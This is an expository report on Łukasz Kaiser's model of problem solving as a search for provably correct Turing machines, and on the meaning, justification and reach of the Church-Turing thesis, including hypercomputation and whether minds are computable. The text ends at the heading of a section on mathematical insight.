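# Problem solving as a search for Turing machines with provable properties, and the Church-Turing thesis behind it

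## The proposal, and the notions of method, machine and proof it uses

A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. Logicians use it to make precise the informal idea of a method, a procedure that gives the right answer to every instance of a problem. Łukasz Kaiser, a computer scientist then at RWTH Aachen in Germany, based a general model of problem solving on Turing machines. His chapter, "Program Search as a Path to Artificial General Intelligence", appeared in Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a collection on systems that could handle many kinds of problem and learn to handle new ones. In Kaiser's model, solving a problem means finding a Turing machine that meets the problem's requirements and a proof that it does.

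His own example is sorting cards. There are many ways to sort a pack, some better than others, and each corresponds to a machine that takes in the cards and returns them. A machine counts as a solution only if it returns them in the right order. Someone who lacks a way to sort cards has this requirement but no machine that meets it, and solving the problem means finding one.

Kaiser thought an adequate mathematical definition of intelligence would be hard to develop. He saw the core of intelligence as the general ability to learn from experience, including learning new ways to use existing knowledge and better ways to learn, although people usually notice intelligence when somebody uses knowledge cleverly. He thought that working out a new method while knowing only the goal was a better sign of intelligence than solving separate tasks. The passage from a goal to a method can also be stated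 exactly in logic. He therefore left intelligence undefined, defined a search for programs, and argued that the search covers what people informally mean by the word.

Marcus Hutter, another contributor to the collection, began instead with an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible. The editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, favoured definitions of intelligence as the maximisation of some quantity by a system that interacts with a changing environment. They nevertheless grouped Kaiser's chapter with those of Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, since all three treat intelligence in terms of the space of possible programs.

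### Effective methods and Turing machines

Logicians use "effective method" in a narrower sense than the everyday word "method", and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines it by four conditions. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. Following them without error produces the desired result in a finite number of steps. A human could, at least in principle, follow them with no equipment except pencil and paper. Following them takes no insight or ingenuity.

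The encyclopedia's example of an effective method is the truth-table test, which determines whether a formula built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" is true whatever the facts are. One writes down every combination of true and false for the simple statements, works out the formula for each, and checks whether it ever comes out false. Ten simple statements already require 1,024 rows, so the test is impractical by hand for long formulas. It is still an effective method, because the definition sets no limit on time or paper.

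The definition's weak point is its last condition, which leaves "ingenuity" unexplained. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, replaced it with something exact by simplifying what a person does when calculating on squared paper. The paper becomes a tape divided into squares, each blank or containing one symbol from a finite set. The person becomes a device that can be in one of finitely many states and reads one square at a time. The device's state and the square's contents determine everything it does next: what it writes on the square, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters.

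For example, the rules below, adapted from *Example Turing Machine* (2025), a page of course notes, define a small machine that adds one to a binary number. It starts in the state "seek" on the leftmost digit.

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
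| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven. The machine moves right over the four digits without changing them. On the fifth step it reads the blank after the last digit, moves left and enters the "carry" state. There it reads a 1, writes 0 and moves left, so the tape holds 1010. It reads another 1, writes 0 and moves left, so the tape holds 1000. On the eighth step it reads a 0, writes 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The last row of the table covers numbers such as 11 (three), where the carry moves past the leftmost digit and the machine writes a new digit, giving 100.

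A program is a finite text that describes a Turing machine. This report uses "program" and "machine" interchangeably where the difference doesn't matter. A function is computable if some Turing machine outputs its value for every input. Adding one is computable, as the table shows. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that every function calculable by an effective method is computable by a Turing machine. Logicians accept it on strong but informal evidence. Conversely, every function computable by a Turing machine is calculable by an effective method, because a person can work through any rule table by hand, as shown earlier.

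### A list of all machines, and a machine that runs them

Rule tables are finite, and Turing found a way to turn each one into a whole number. He numbered the states and symbols, then wrote them as letters. State 1 becomes DA, state 2 becomes DAA, and so on. The blank, which is symbol 0, becomes D, symbol 1 becomes DC, and symbol 2 becomes DCC. L, R and N stand for a move left, a move right and no move, and semicolons separate the rules. If "seek" is state 1 and the digit 0 is symbol 1, the first row of the adding machine reads DADCDCRDA. Turing then replaced the letters and semicolons with digits (A with 1, C with 2, D with 3, L with 4, R with 5, N with 6, the semicolon with 7), so this row becomes 313232531. The whole table becomes one long number, from which anyone can recover the table.

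It follows that one can list every Turing machine by decoding the whole numbers in order and discarding those that do not encode a proper table. Most functions appear on the list repeatedly because, as Turing noted, one can add irrelevant lines to a table without changing what the machine computes. Kaiser instead orders the programs by length, which works just as well because there are only finitely many of each length.

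A rule table written as a string of symbols can be put on the tape of another machine. Turing worked out the full rules of a universal machine, which reads the description of any machine and does what that machine would do. It keeps on its tape a series of snapshots of the other machine, each recording the symbols on that machine's tape, the square it is reading and its current state. To produce the next snapshot, it finds the rule in the description that matches the current state and symbol, and writes out the result of applying it. Ordinary digital computers, which store their programs, work on the same principle. A procedure that searches for machines can therefore write out candidates as text and try them, without anyone building a new device for each.

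### The halting problem

The adding machine always stops. With a slight change to its third row, so that the machine responded to a blank by moving right and staying in "seek", it would move along the empty tape for ever. In this case the fault is easy to see from the table. The halting problem is to find a general procedure that correctly reports, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop.

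No Turing machine can do this. Suppose that a machine H could, and that it outputs "yes" if a program stops on a given input and "no" if it runs for ever. We could then build a second machine, D, that takes a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. D goes into an endless loop if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops if H outputs that it doesn't, and runs for ever if H outputs that it stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. This kind of proof is called a diagonal argument because it pairs each item in a list with its own position in the list.

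Turing himself proved something slightly different, because his machines were meant to print the digits of an infinite binary fraction without ever stopping. He called a machine "circle-free" if it goes on printing digits for ever. If there were a test for this, one could build a machine that goes through the list of all machines, picks out the circle-free ones, and prints the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. Each stage would finish, so this machine would also be circle-free and appear on the list. Say it is the hundredth circle-free machine. To print its hundredth digit, it would have to follow its own instructions for computing that digit, which lead back to the same step, so it would never print the digit. This contradicts its being circle-free, so the test cannot exist. Turing went on to show that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine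 will ever print a particular symbol.

If a program halts, running it on a universal machine will eventually show this, but no general method recognises every program that never halts. Similarly, a systematic search for a proof will eventually find one if it exists, but may run forever if none does.

### Formulas and proofs

Kaiser writes a problem's requirements as formulas of first-order logic. These formulas contain names and variables for objects, symbols for relations between objects, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃), which range over the objects. A formula with a variable x that no quantifier governs expresses a condition on x. If x stands for a Turing machine, the formula is a specification of what the machine must do to count as a solution.

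Let Out(x, n, t, y) mean that machine x, started on the input n, stops after t steps with y on its tape. The specification for adding one is then

∀n ∃t Out(x, n, t, n + 1).

In words, for every number n there is a number of steps after which x stops with n + 1 on the tape. For the cards, with s standing for any order in which the pack may arrive, it could be

∀s ∃t ∃y (Out(x, s, t, y) ∧ SameCards(s, y) ∧ Ordered(y)),

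where ∧ means "and".

One can define the relation Out in terms of single steps instead of taking it for granted. Turing did so with a few relations: a certain square bears a certain symbol in a certain snapshot, the machine is looking at a certain square, it is in a certain state, and one snapshot comes directly after another. The fourth row of the adding machine then becomes a conditional. If in one snapshot the machine is in "carry" and is looking at a square that bears 1, then in the next snapshot that square bears 0, all other squares are unchanged, the machine is looking at the square to the left, and it is still in "carry". Joining the conditionals for all the rows gives a complete description of the machine in logical notation.

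A formal proof is a finite list of formulas. Each one either is an axiom, accepted at the outset, or follows from earlier formulas by one of a few fixed rules. A typical rule lets us write B if the list already contains A and "if A then B". The last formula is the one proved. A property of a machine is provable if somebody could derive it in this way from fixed axioms, which requires more than the property being true.

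A machine can check a formal proof by comparing the form of each line with the axioms and the earlier lines. After finitely many comparisons, the proof has passed or failed. The machine does not need to understand what the formulas mean. It only needs to determine whether a given formula is an axiom, which is why Kaiser asks for a computable set of axioms.

Turing described a machine that searches for proofs and produces all provable formulas one after another. Each proof can be treated as a series of choices between two options, so a string of zeros and ones determines it. The machine goes through these strings in order and carries out the corresponding proofs. It will eventually reach a proof of any provable formula, but if a formula is not provable, the search runs forever, and we can never conclude from its failure so far that no proof exists.

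No procedure can remove this defect in general. The German word *Entscheidungsproblem*, in Turing's title, means "decision problem". It refers to the demand, made prominent by the mathematician David Hilbert, for an effective method to decide whether any given first-order formula is provable. For each machine, Turing constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A general test for provability could therefore be used to determine which machines ever print a 0, and he had already shown that no machine can determine this for all machines. Church had published a different proof of the same negative result a few months earlier.

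The adding machine shows what a proof contributes beyond a successful trial. The run on 1011 establishes that the machine works for eleven. To cover every number, write the input as some string of digits w, followed by a 0, followed by k ones (k may be zero). If w also stands for the value of its digits, the value of the input is

w · 2^(k+1) + 2^k − 1.

In the state "carry" the machine turns the k ones into zeros and the 0 before them into a 1, and leaves w unchanged. The value is now w · 2^(k+1) + 2^k, which is one more than before. If the number consists only of k ones, its value is 2^k − 1, and the machine turns it into a 1 followed by k zeros, which is 2^k. The argument also shows that an input of L digits ending in k ones takes L + k + 2 steps, so 1011 takes eight. A formal proof would break this argument into many small lines that a machine could check.

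### The argument in five premises

With these notions in hand, the argument in the opening pages of Kaiser's chapter comes down to the following.

1. A Turing machine can represent any method for solving a task.
2. A first-order formula about machines can express the requirements on a solution.
3. So to solve a problem is to find a machine that satisfies the formula.
4. No general procedure can determine whether such a machine exists, so one should ask only for machines that come with a proof that they satisfy the formula.
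5. Intelligence is chiefly the learning of new methods, so it amounts to improving this search.

Kaiser relies on a broad version of the Church-Turing thesis for the first premise. It holds that a small set of simple operations is enough to compute or model "any complex behaviour of a system", not just the work of a person with pencil and paper. He adds that if human beings are ordinary physical objects, however complex, then a Turing machine can also carry out the procedure that operates in their brains. The choice of simple operations doesn't matter to him, because Turing machines, Church's lambda calculus and the usual programming languages all have the same power.

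The second premise covers more than describing the right output. First-order logic can also express that one solution is better than another, for instance that it sorts the cards in fewer steps, because a formula can refer to the number of steps in a run. Often the goal refers to past experience, such as getting a result like the last one, and Kaiser proposes to write the relevant knowledge into the formula. He then uses the Church-Turing thesis a second time to argue that if a Turing machine can verify whether a solution is correct, first-order logic, or even a limited part of it, can specify every problem that an intelligent agent will ever have to solve.

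The fourth premise deals with the limits that Turing found. Kaiser states without proof that the existence of a suitable machine is undecidable, but this follows quickly from the halting problem. Suppose we want a machine that prints the number of steps a program p takes on a given input before it stops. If p stops, some machine prints that number, but if p never stops, there is no number to print, so no suitable machine exists. A general test for whether a suitable machine exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

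Asking for a proof along with the machine avoids this problem, with a drawback Kaiser thinks an agent can accept. He writes that an agent normally wants to solve a problem that has a solution, and that it should be clear the solution is correct once the agent has found it. If no solution exists, or nobody can prove that a candidate is correct, the agent has to do something else, such as ask another agent for help or try again later. Kaiser leaves these cases out of his model, along with the question of when an agent should give up.

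What remains is an exact problem. Kaiser describes Turing machines within set theory and takes as his axioms those of Zermelo and Fraenkel, the standard ones for modern mathematics. The program search problem is then:

> Given a first-order formula φ(x₁, …, x_k) whose free variables stand for Turing machines, find Turing machines m₁, …, m_k and a proof of φ(m₁, …, m_k).

The formula may concern several machines at once, though the card example has only one (k is 1). The input is a specification, and the output is the machines and the proof. For the formula for adding one, a correct output would be the six-row table above and the argument about w and k, written out in full. Anyone can check a proof mechanically, so the procedure Kaiser calls PSP0, which tries all machines and all proofs in order of length, finds a solution whenever there is one.

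The fifth premise connects program search back to intelligence through learning. PSP0 treats every new problem as if it were the first, whereas an agent that learns should get better with practice. Kaiser therefore takes learning to mean that the search procedure improves: after solving a number of problems, it should solve similar ones more efficiently. The search procedure is also a program, and finding a faster one is a requirement like any other, provided that "faster" has been defined, so the procedure can treat its own improvement as another problem to solve. Kaiser concludes that developing a practical algorithm for program search is a way to create artificial intelligence.

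## What the Church-Turing thesis says and why it is accepted

Kaiser replaces methods with machines, a step that depends on the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis has so many readings that Boker and Dershowitz set out to put them in order in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*. The original reading, which has the best support, is that if a person with pencil and paper can calculate a function by an effective method, then some Turing machine computes it.

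The converse is easy to justify, because a person can follow any Turing machine's rules by hand. If both directions hold, "effectively calculable" and "computable" describe the same functions. The contested direction covers every method a person could follow by rote, including methods nobody has thought of yet. A counterexample would be a function that no Turing machine computes but for which somebody can write down complete instructions.

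The instructions have to be complete from the start. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) discussed the sequence whose nth digit is 1 if the nth machine goes on printing digits forever, and 0 otherwise. No machine computes this sequence. For all Turing knew, people might be able to work out as many of its digits as they liked, but they would need an essentially new method every so often. The sequence is not a counterexample to the thesis, because finding the next method takes ingenuity.

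### Can a claim about an informal notion be proved?

The thesis connects an exact notion, computability, with an informal one, effective calculability. Church proposed to define effectively calculable functions as those his formal systems could calculate. The logician Emil Post, who had independently arrived at nearly the same machine as Turing, objected that calling this a definition concealed a claim that needed "continual verification". Church's student Stephen Kleene later named the claim a thesis. He held that nobody could prove it because the informal notion was vague.

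Vagueness alone does not rule out a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Elliott Mendelson pointed out in 1990 that the easy half connects the same two notions and has a clear proof. The contested half is harder because proving it takes a premise about all effective methods that is exact enough to reason from, while the easy half only requires showing that one kind of procedure, working through a rule table, meets the conditions for an effective method.

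Turing compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which people understand well enough until someone asks whether it covers tomatoes, coal or viruses. To prove something about all systematic methods, one would have to be able to tell whether any proposed method counts as one. He thought a closely related claim was "something between a theorem and a definition", and that propaganda suited it better than proof.

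### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing asked what such a person can do while calculating, and argued for several limits.

The person can use only finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would look so alike that nobody could tell them apart. In a footnote, Turing treats a symbol as a patch of ink inside a square and measures the distance between two symbols by the effort needed to move the ink to turn one into the other. Any infinite collection of symbols then contains pairs that are as close together as one likes. The limit matters little, because a person who runs out of symbols can combine them into strings, as we do with digits.

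There is also a limit, B, on how many squares the person can take in at once. Turing's example is that we cannot tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. When the person looks elsewhere, the new squares lie within a fixed distance, L, of a square they were just looking at. Turing argued that a person can jump further by looking for a label, as readers do when they turn back to a numbered theorem, only if the label is short enough to recognize at a glance. To find Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper, a reader would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, which is a series of small steps.

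Finally, Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter. He argued, as he had for symbols, that among infinitely many states some would be close enough for the person to confuse them. A person can also avoid complicated states of mind by writing more down. The state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step, which changes at most one symbol.

Each of these limits corresponds to a feature of a machine:

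| Person | Machine |
|---|---|
| Writes on squared paper | Writes on a tape divided into squares |
| Can distinguish finitely many symbols | Has a finite alphabet |
| Has finitely many relevant states of mind | Has finitely many internal states |
| Sees at most B squares at once | Scans B squares at once |
| Shifts attention by at most L squares | Moves by at most L squares |
| Changes at most one symbol in a step | Writes on one scanned square in a step |
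| Acts on the state of mind and the symbols in view | Follows a finite table of rules |

An ordinary Turing machine, which scans one square and moves one square at a time, can imitate this machine. If the B squares are side by side, it visits them in turn, records their contents in its internal state, and replaces a move of L squares with L single moves. This takes more states, but still finitely many. For example, with ten symbols and B equal to 3, there are 1,000 patterns to distinguish. For a person with 50 states of mind, that makes 50,000 combinations, and the machine needs some further states for moving.

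Turing also gave a version of the argument that avoids states of mind, which some readers may distrust. In this version, the person stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note must contain enough instructions to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape then fully determine how far the work has got.

The argument still has gaps. Turing's student Robin Gandy thought that Turing moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a tape, since squares that touch on paper may end up far apart on the tape. Dershowitz and Gurevich ask in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (2008) whether strings of symbols can represent every elaborate data structure. Gödel objected in 1972 that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit.

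Gödel's objection is serious if the claim that there are finitely many states rests on a supposed fact about human minds. But the claim can rest instead on the notion of an effective method, which consists of finitely many instructions and requires no ingenuity. Somebody who needs new ideas to continue is no longer following such a method, so Turing does not have to show that human thought is finite in general.

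### Agreement between definitions, and Gödel's change of mind

Church had based his definition on the lambda calculus, in which one calculates the values of a function by repeatedly substituting expressions into other expressions. Gödel developed another definition from a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, using what are now called recursive functions. Its usual modern form starts with very simple functions, such as adding one, and builds others by applying one function to the result of another, by defining the value at n + 1 from the value at n, and by searching for the smallest number that meets a condition.

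Church and Kleene proved that these two definitions cover the same functions. In an appendix to his paper, Turing outlined a proof that the lambda calculus and his machines also cover the same functions. For one direction, he described a machine that goes through all the expressions obtainable from a given lambda expression and compares each with the expressions for the possible answers. Later definitions, including Post's systems and idealised programming languages, give the same class.

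Examples also support the thesis, since every effectively calculable function that anybody has examined has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine. Turing showed that his machines can produce the digits of π, e and every real algebraic number (every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). Kleene added that for every known way of making new effective methods from old ones, there is a matching way of making new machines from old ones.

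Dershowitz and Gurevich find this evidence weak. Definitions can agree and still all leave something out, and Georg Kreisel asked in 1965 what excludes "a systematic error". There is a precedent in the primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923. One can calculate them with loops whose number of repetitions is known before each loop begins, and for some time people thought they were all the functions one could calculate. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that is clearly calculable but not primitive recursive.

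A diagonal argument also shows that the primitive recursive functions do not include every function a person can calculate. Their definitions can be listed, and each function yields a value for every input. A person can therefore calculate a new function by applying the nth function on the list to n and adding one. This new function differs from every function on the list. The same argument fails for Turing machines because a list of all of them includes some that never stop. Running the nth machine on n may therefore never produce a value to add one to, and no machine can pick out the machines that always stop. The objection that refuted the earlier proposal therefore does not refute the thesis, though Kreisel's more general worry remains.

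Gödel's change of mind suggests that Turing's analysis is a stronger reason to accept the thesis than the agreement between definitions. In the mid-1930s he called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and doubted that his own recursive functions included every computable function. He accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version, which he later described as correct beyond any doubt. Since all three definitions pick out the same functions, it was evidently Turing's reasoning that persuaded him. Moschovakis also regards Turing's arguments as pivotal in the quick acceptance of the thesis.

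### Attempts to prove the thesis from axioms

Around 1934, Gödel suggested to Church writing down axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and seeing what followed. Gandy applied this approach to machines in 1980. His axioms cover devices that work in separate steps and may change many parts at once, provided each change has only local causes. He proved that a Turing machine can simulate any such device. Wilfried Sieg returned to the human calculator and turned Turing's limits on what a person can do when calculating into four axioms.

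Dershowitz and Gurevich wanted axioms that did not tie the calculation to any one kind of data. They have four, which in simplified form are:

1. **Sequential time.** An algorithm goes through separate states, and each state determines the next, if there is one.
2. **Abstract state.** A state consists of objects and functions on them, named in a fixed finite vocabulary. Only the relations between the objects matter, not what the objects are.
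3. **Bounded exploration.** There is a fixed finite list of expressions such that any two states giving them the same values change in the same way.
4. **Arithmetical state.** The algorithm starts with nothing except its input, elementary arithmetic and the basic operations on true and false.

The argument depends mostly on bounded exploration. This corresponds to Turing's limit on how many squares a person can see at once, but it also applies to lists, graphs or matrices. Suppose an algorithm must check whether a function f takes the value f(n) for any number smaller than n. The larger n is, the more values there are to look up, so the algorithm cannot do this in one step unless the check is one of its basic operations. Otherwise, it has to go through the values one by one.

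Gurevich had already proved that a finite program can reproduce, step for step, any process that satisfies the first three axioms. The program consists of commands of the form "if these expressions have equal values, store this value there". When the starting operations are those of elementary arithmetic, the program can be written in an ordinary programming language. The process therefore computes a recursive function, which a Turing machine can also compute.

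The restriction on starting operations is necessary because the other three axioms would allow an algorithm that had the solution to the halting problem built in. Euclid's method for finding a common divisor also satisfies those three axioms even when it operates on exact real numbers, which nobody can write out in full. For algorithms that use strings or graphs as well as numbers, Dershowitz and Gurevich relax the restriction, requiring only that recursive functions on numbers can reproduce the starting operations under some coding. A sceptic might object that this puts the notion of a recursive function, which the proof is meant to justify, into the axioms. The version limited to elementary arithmetic avoids this objection.

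Kripke (2000), in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, complained that logicians had put too much emphasis on Turing's paper as the justification for the thesis. In 2013 he published an alternative justification, inspired by a less famous argument in Turing's paper. He treats a calculation as a deduction from its instructions. For example, if the instructions are to store 2 in a location r and then add 3 to its contents, it follows logically that r contains 5.

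Kripke then assumes that first-order logic can express every step of a mathematical argument. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever follows logically from first-order premises has a formal proof from them. Turing's proof-searching machine will therefore eventually find the proof that gives the result of the calculation. The argument depends mostly on the assumption about first-order logic, which logicians call "Hilbert's thesis", although Hilbert thought that mathematics also needed second-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Turing might have said that this assumption, too, rests on an appeal to intuition.

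Every proof of this kind faces the same difficulty, because it will convince only people who already accept that its axioms give a satisfactory account of effective calculability, which is another unproved thesis. The encyclopedia adds that Dershowitz and Gurevich do not quite prove Church's claim, since their theorem does not mention effective calculability.

Dershowitz and Gurevich acknowledge that the verification Post asked for must now focus on the axioms. This is still better than arguing about the thesis as a whole, because anyone who believes that some effective method goes beyond Turing machines has to say which axiom it breaks. Gandy described Turing's analysis as the outline of a proof, and it supports the theorem that if Turing's limits apply to a person who is calculating, a Turing machine can do that person's work. Nobody has mathematically proved that the limits apply to every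 effective method. But Kaiser can rely on the thesis with some confidence when the method he wants to replace is a finite list of instructions that a person could follow by rote.

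## How far the thesis reaches: minds, physical systems and informal methods

Kaiser's broad version of the thesis covers brains and even thunderstorms, though neither works through a list of instructions with pencil and paper. His evidence, unlike Turing's, is that in more than fifty years nobody had found a physical system, classical or quantum, that could compute more than a Turing machine. This is relevant to what physical objects can do but has little bearing on what a clerk can calculate by rote.

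Kaiser's argument involves three claims, each of which needs its own support.

| Claim | What it is about | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Church-Turing thesis | Functions a person can calculate by an effective method | Complete written instructions for calculating an uncomputable function |
| Physical Church-Turing thesis | Functions any physical system can compute | A device that produces the values of an uncomputable function |
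| Simulation of minds | What people do in response to what they perceive | A mental ability that no program can reproduce |

The Church-Turing thesis does not imply the physical Church-Turing thesis. Turing's limits apply to a person who is calculating, and they may not apply to other physical systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gandy was perhaps the first to distinguish the two claims explicitly, and he noted that Turing never said his limits applied to mechanical devices.

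Kaiser infers from brains being physical that a Turing machine can do what they do, and calls this a straightforward consequence of the Church-Turing thesis. It does follow from his own broad version of the thesis, but the version logicians accept supports it only if brains work by effective methods, which Kaiser doesn't show. To reach his conclusion from that premise alone, he needs the physical thesis, in a form that covers simulating physical systems.

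### Copeland's criticism

The philosopher Jack Copeland has objected to this kind of step for decades. In *The Broad Conception of Computation* (1997), he called it a myth that Turing's 1936 article set a limit on what machines can compute. He thought the myth had passed into cognitive science and the philosophy of mind "to wide and pernicious effect".

Copeland's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis collects examples. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 1980 that all attempts to formulate a general notion of mechanism had led to the same class of functions. But the formulations he had in mind, by Turing, Church, Post and others, were definitions of an effective method. Their agreement is evidence about what people can calculate, and some machine might still do more. The same objection applies to Kaiser's remark that Turing machines, the lambda calculus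 and programming languages all have the same power.

John Searle is a more surprising example, because he is known for arguing that running a program is never enough for understanding. He wrote in 1992 that a digital computer can simulate the brain, and that this follows trivially from Church's thesis, which he took to cover anything one can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. Samuel Guttenplan made a similar claim about any relation between inputs and outputs that mathematics can describe. Guttenplan's version is false, because the halting problem defines an exact relation between programs and the answers "yes" and "no" that no Turing machine computes.

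Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher of mind, borrows Copeland's name for the mistake. In *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, he defines it as supposing that some idea of Church's or Turing's entails that the mind can be explained computationally. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, he reports his astonishment at later finding the fallacy in an encyclopedia entry printed under his own name. In *Computationalism, the Church-Turing Thesis, and the Church-Turing Fallacy*, he argues that before applying the thesis to something, one must show that it is computable in the informal sense used in mathematics, which the thesis cannot establish by itself.

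Some philosophers reply that Copeland is the one reinterpreting the thesis, to allow for machines that compute more than people can. Turing's words favour Copeland. In 1950 he wrote that digital computers were intended to carry out any operation a human computer could, so he took the person as the standard for the machine. Even if Copeland were wrong about the history, Turing's argument would still be about people who calculate, and the wider claims would need other evidence.

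### Evidence about physical systems

Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a physical version of the thesis in 1985. Wolfram held that universal computers can simulate any physical system. Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine cannot do this perfectly, because quantities in classical physics vary continuously and a Turing machine works with separate symbols. Copeland and Oron Shagrir therefore claim only that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the truth of this claim an open question.

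Gandy's theorem gives some support to the thesis for physical devices, at least those whose parts have a minimum size and whose signals have a maximum speed. Quantum computers also fit the thesis. They may solve some problems much faster than a Turing machine, but given enough time a Turing machine can calculate the probability of each possible result.

Other results fit the thesis less easily. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics can start from computable conditions and develop in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. More recently, Toby Cubitt and colleagues described model materials for which determining whether there is a gap between the lowest energy level and the next is at least as hard as solving the halting problem. Cubitt admits that the models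 are somewhat artificial. The result also doesn't rule out simulating these materials, just as a universal machine can run a program even when nobody can tell whether it will stop.

A hypercomputer would be a device that computes a function no Turing machine can compute. One example is the accelerating Turing machine, which might take one second for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before. It would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether a program stops, it writes 0 on a square reserved for the answer and then simulates the program. If the program stops, the machine goes back and changes the 0 to 1. After two seconds, the square holds 1 if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't.

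But such a machine soon has to exceed the speed of light. If its squares are one centimetre wide, light takes about 33 trillionths of a second to cross one, but the thirty-sixth step has to finish in 29 trillionths. Smaller squares would only postpone the problem, and squares made of atoms cannot shrink for ever.

István Németi and colleagues propose running a computer at normal speed and using the effect of gravity on clocks. In general relativity, an observer could in principle follow a path along which the computer's endless future fits into a finite stretch of the observer's own time. The computer sends a signal if its program stops. If no signal has arrived by the end of that stretch, the program runs for ever. Németi's group argues that this doesn't conflict with accepted physics and that people might one day build such a device. It would need a computer that never broke down or ran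 out of tape or energy, and a region of space and time with the right shape.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied neural networks whose connection strengths have infinitely many digits. If the digits of one strength encode the solution to the halting problem, the network can solve the problem by reading those digits. Martin Davis, the logician who formulated the halting problem in the 1950s, objected that such a network produces an uncomputable result only because somebody has put an uncomputable number into it. Nobody can set or measure a physical quantity to infinitely many digits.

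Nobody has built a hypercomputer, because each of these designs requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, infinite running time or infinite precision. A hypercomputer would also be hard to recognise, because any finite list of its answers could have come from a Turing machine with those answers written into its rule table. We would have to rely on a physical theory of how the device worked.

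No one has found a hypercomputer, which is good evidence that the devices we know how to build can't compute anything a Turing machine can't. It is probably good evidence about brains too. A brain is warm and noisy and works for a limited time, so it seems unlikely to achieve infinite precision or carry out infinitely many steps.

### From brains to minds

Even if the physical thesis is true, a program can do what a mind does only if what people do depends on physical processes and an approximate simulation of those processes is good enough. Turing defended approximation in 1950. He conceded that the nervous system isn't a machine with separate states, but argued that a digital computer could give the same kinds of answers with about the right frequencies, so a questioner would not notice the difference.

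Small errors in a brain simulation might grow until it behaved differently from the original brain, much as a weather forecast departs from the weather. That would matter for predicting what a particular person will do next week, but Kaiser only needs a machine that solves problems as well as a person does.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think even this cannot be done. They argue that a brain is a complex system whose states and interactions keep changing each other, and that nobody can model such systems accurately enough for engineering. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) replies that not knowing how to model such systems does not show that modeling them is impossible. He adds that a machine could be intelligent without copying everything about a living brain.

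Kaiser says that ordinary computers could run the brain's procedure "when these get fast enough". But a simulation that is possible in principle may still take longer than the age of the universe. The extended Church-Turing thesis is a separate claim about speed. In Andrew Yao's version, if a device computes a function in T steps, a Turing machine can compute it in at most T^k steps, for some fixed k. Quantum computers may be counterexamples, so Kaiser also has to assume that the brain doesn't gain a large advantage from effects that are slow to simulate.

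### The same answers by a different route

The Church-Turing thesis is about functions. If it is true, then for any effective method, some Turing machine gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but the machine may get them in a completely different way. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, give the example of a child multiplying 771 by 81. She multiplies 771 by 8 to get 6,168, adds a zero to get 61,680, and adds 771 to reach 62,451. Another child who had memorised the product of every pair of numbers below 1,000 would give the same answer just by looking it up in a table of a million entries.

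In Turing's analysis, the machine imitates each step of a person's rote calculation. The thesis does not guarantee such a close match in general. In some parallel systems, for example, many parts change at the same moment. A Turing machine changes only one square at a time, so it cannot reproduce these changes as they happen, though it can calculate the resulting state.

The distinction explains how a program could match a mind even if the brain is not a computer. Rapaport separates the question of whether cognition is computable from whether brains compute it. Zenil (2015) likewise thinks the brain's computational power does not depend on whether it looks like a Turing machine.

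Kaiser concludes from the thesis that one can define "any informally understood method" as a Turing machine. If the method is a way of getting from problems to solutions, and the thesis applies to it, it follows only that some machine gives the same solutions. That machine may differ from a person using the method in its steps, mistakes and running time. This seldom matters to Kaiser, since he judges a machine by whether it meets a specification, and a specification can limit the number of steps if speed is important.

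For any finite record of a person's behaviour, some Turing machine can reproduce it. If a person answers a thousand questions, for example, the machine's rule table can contain all thousand answers. Only a function with infinitely many possible inputs can be uncomputable. Anyone who claims that people can do what no machine can must therefore mean an idealised ability that goes beyond anything a person does in one lifetime.

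### Mathematical insight

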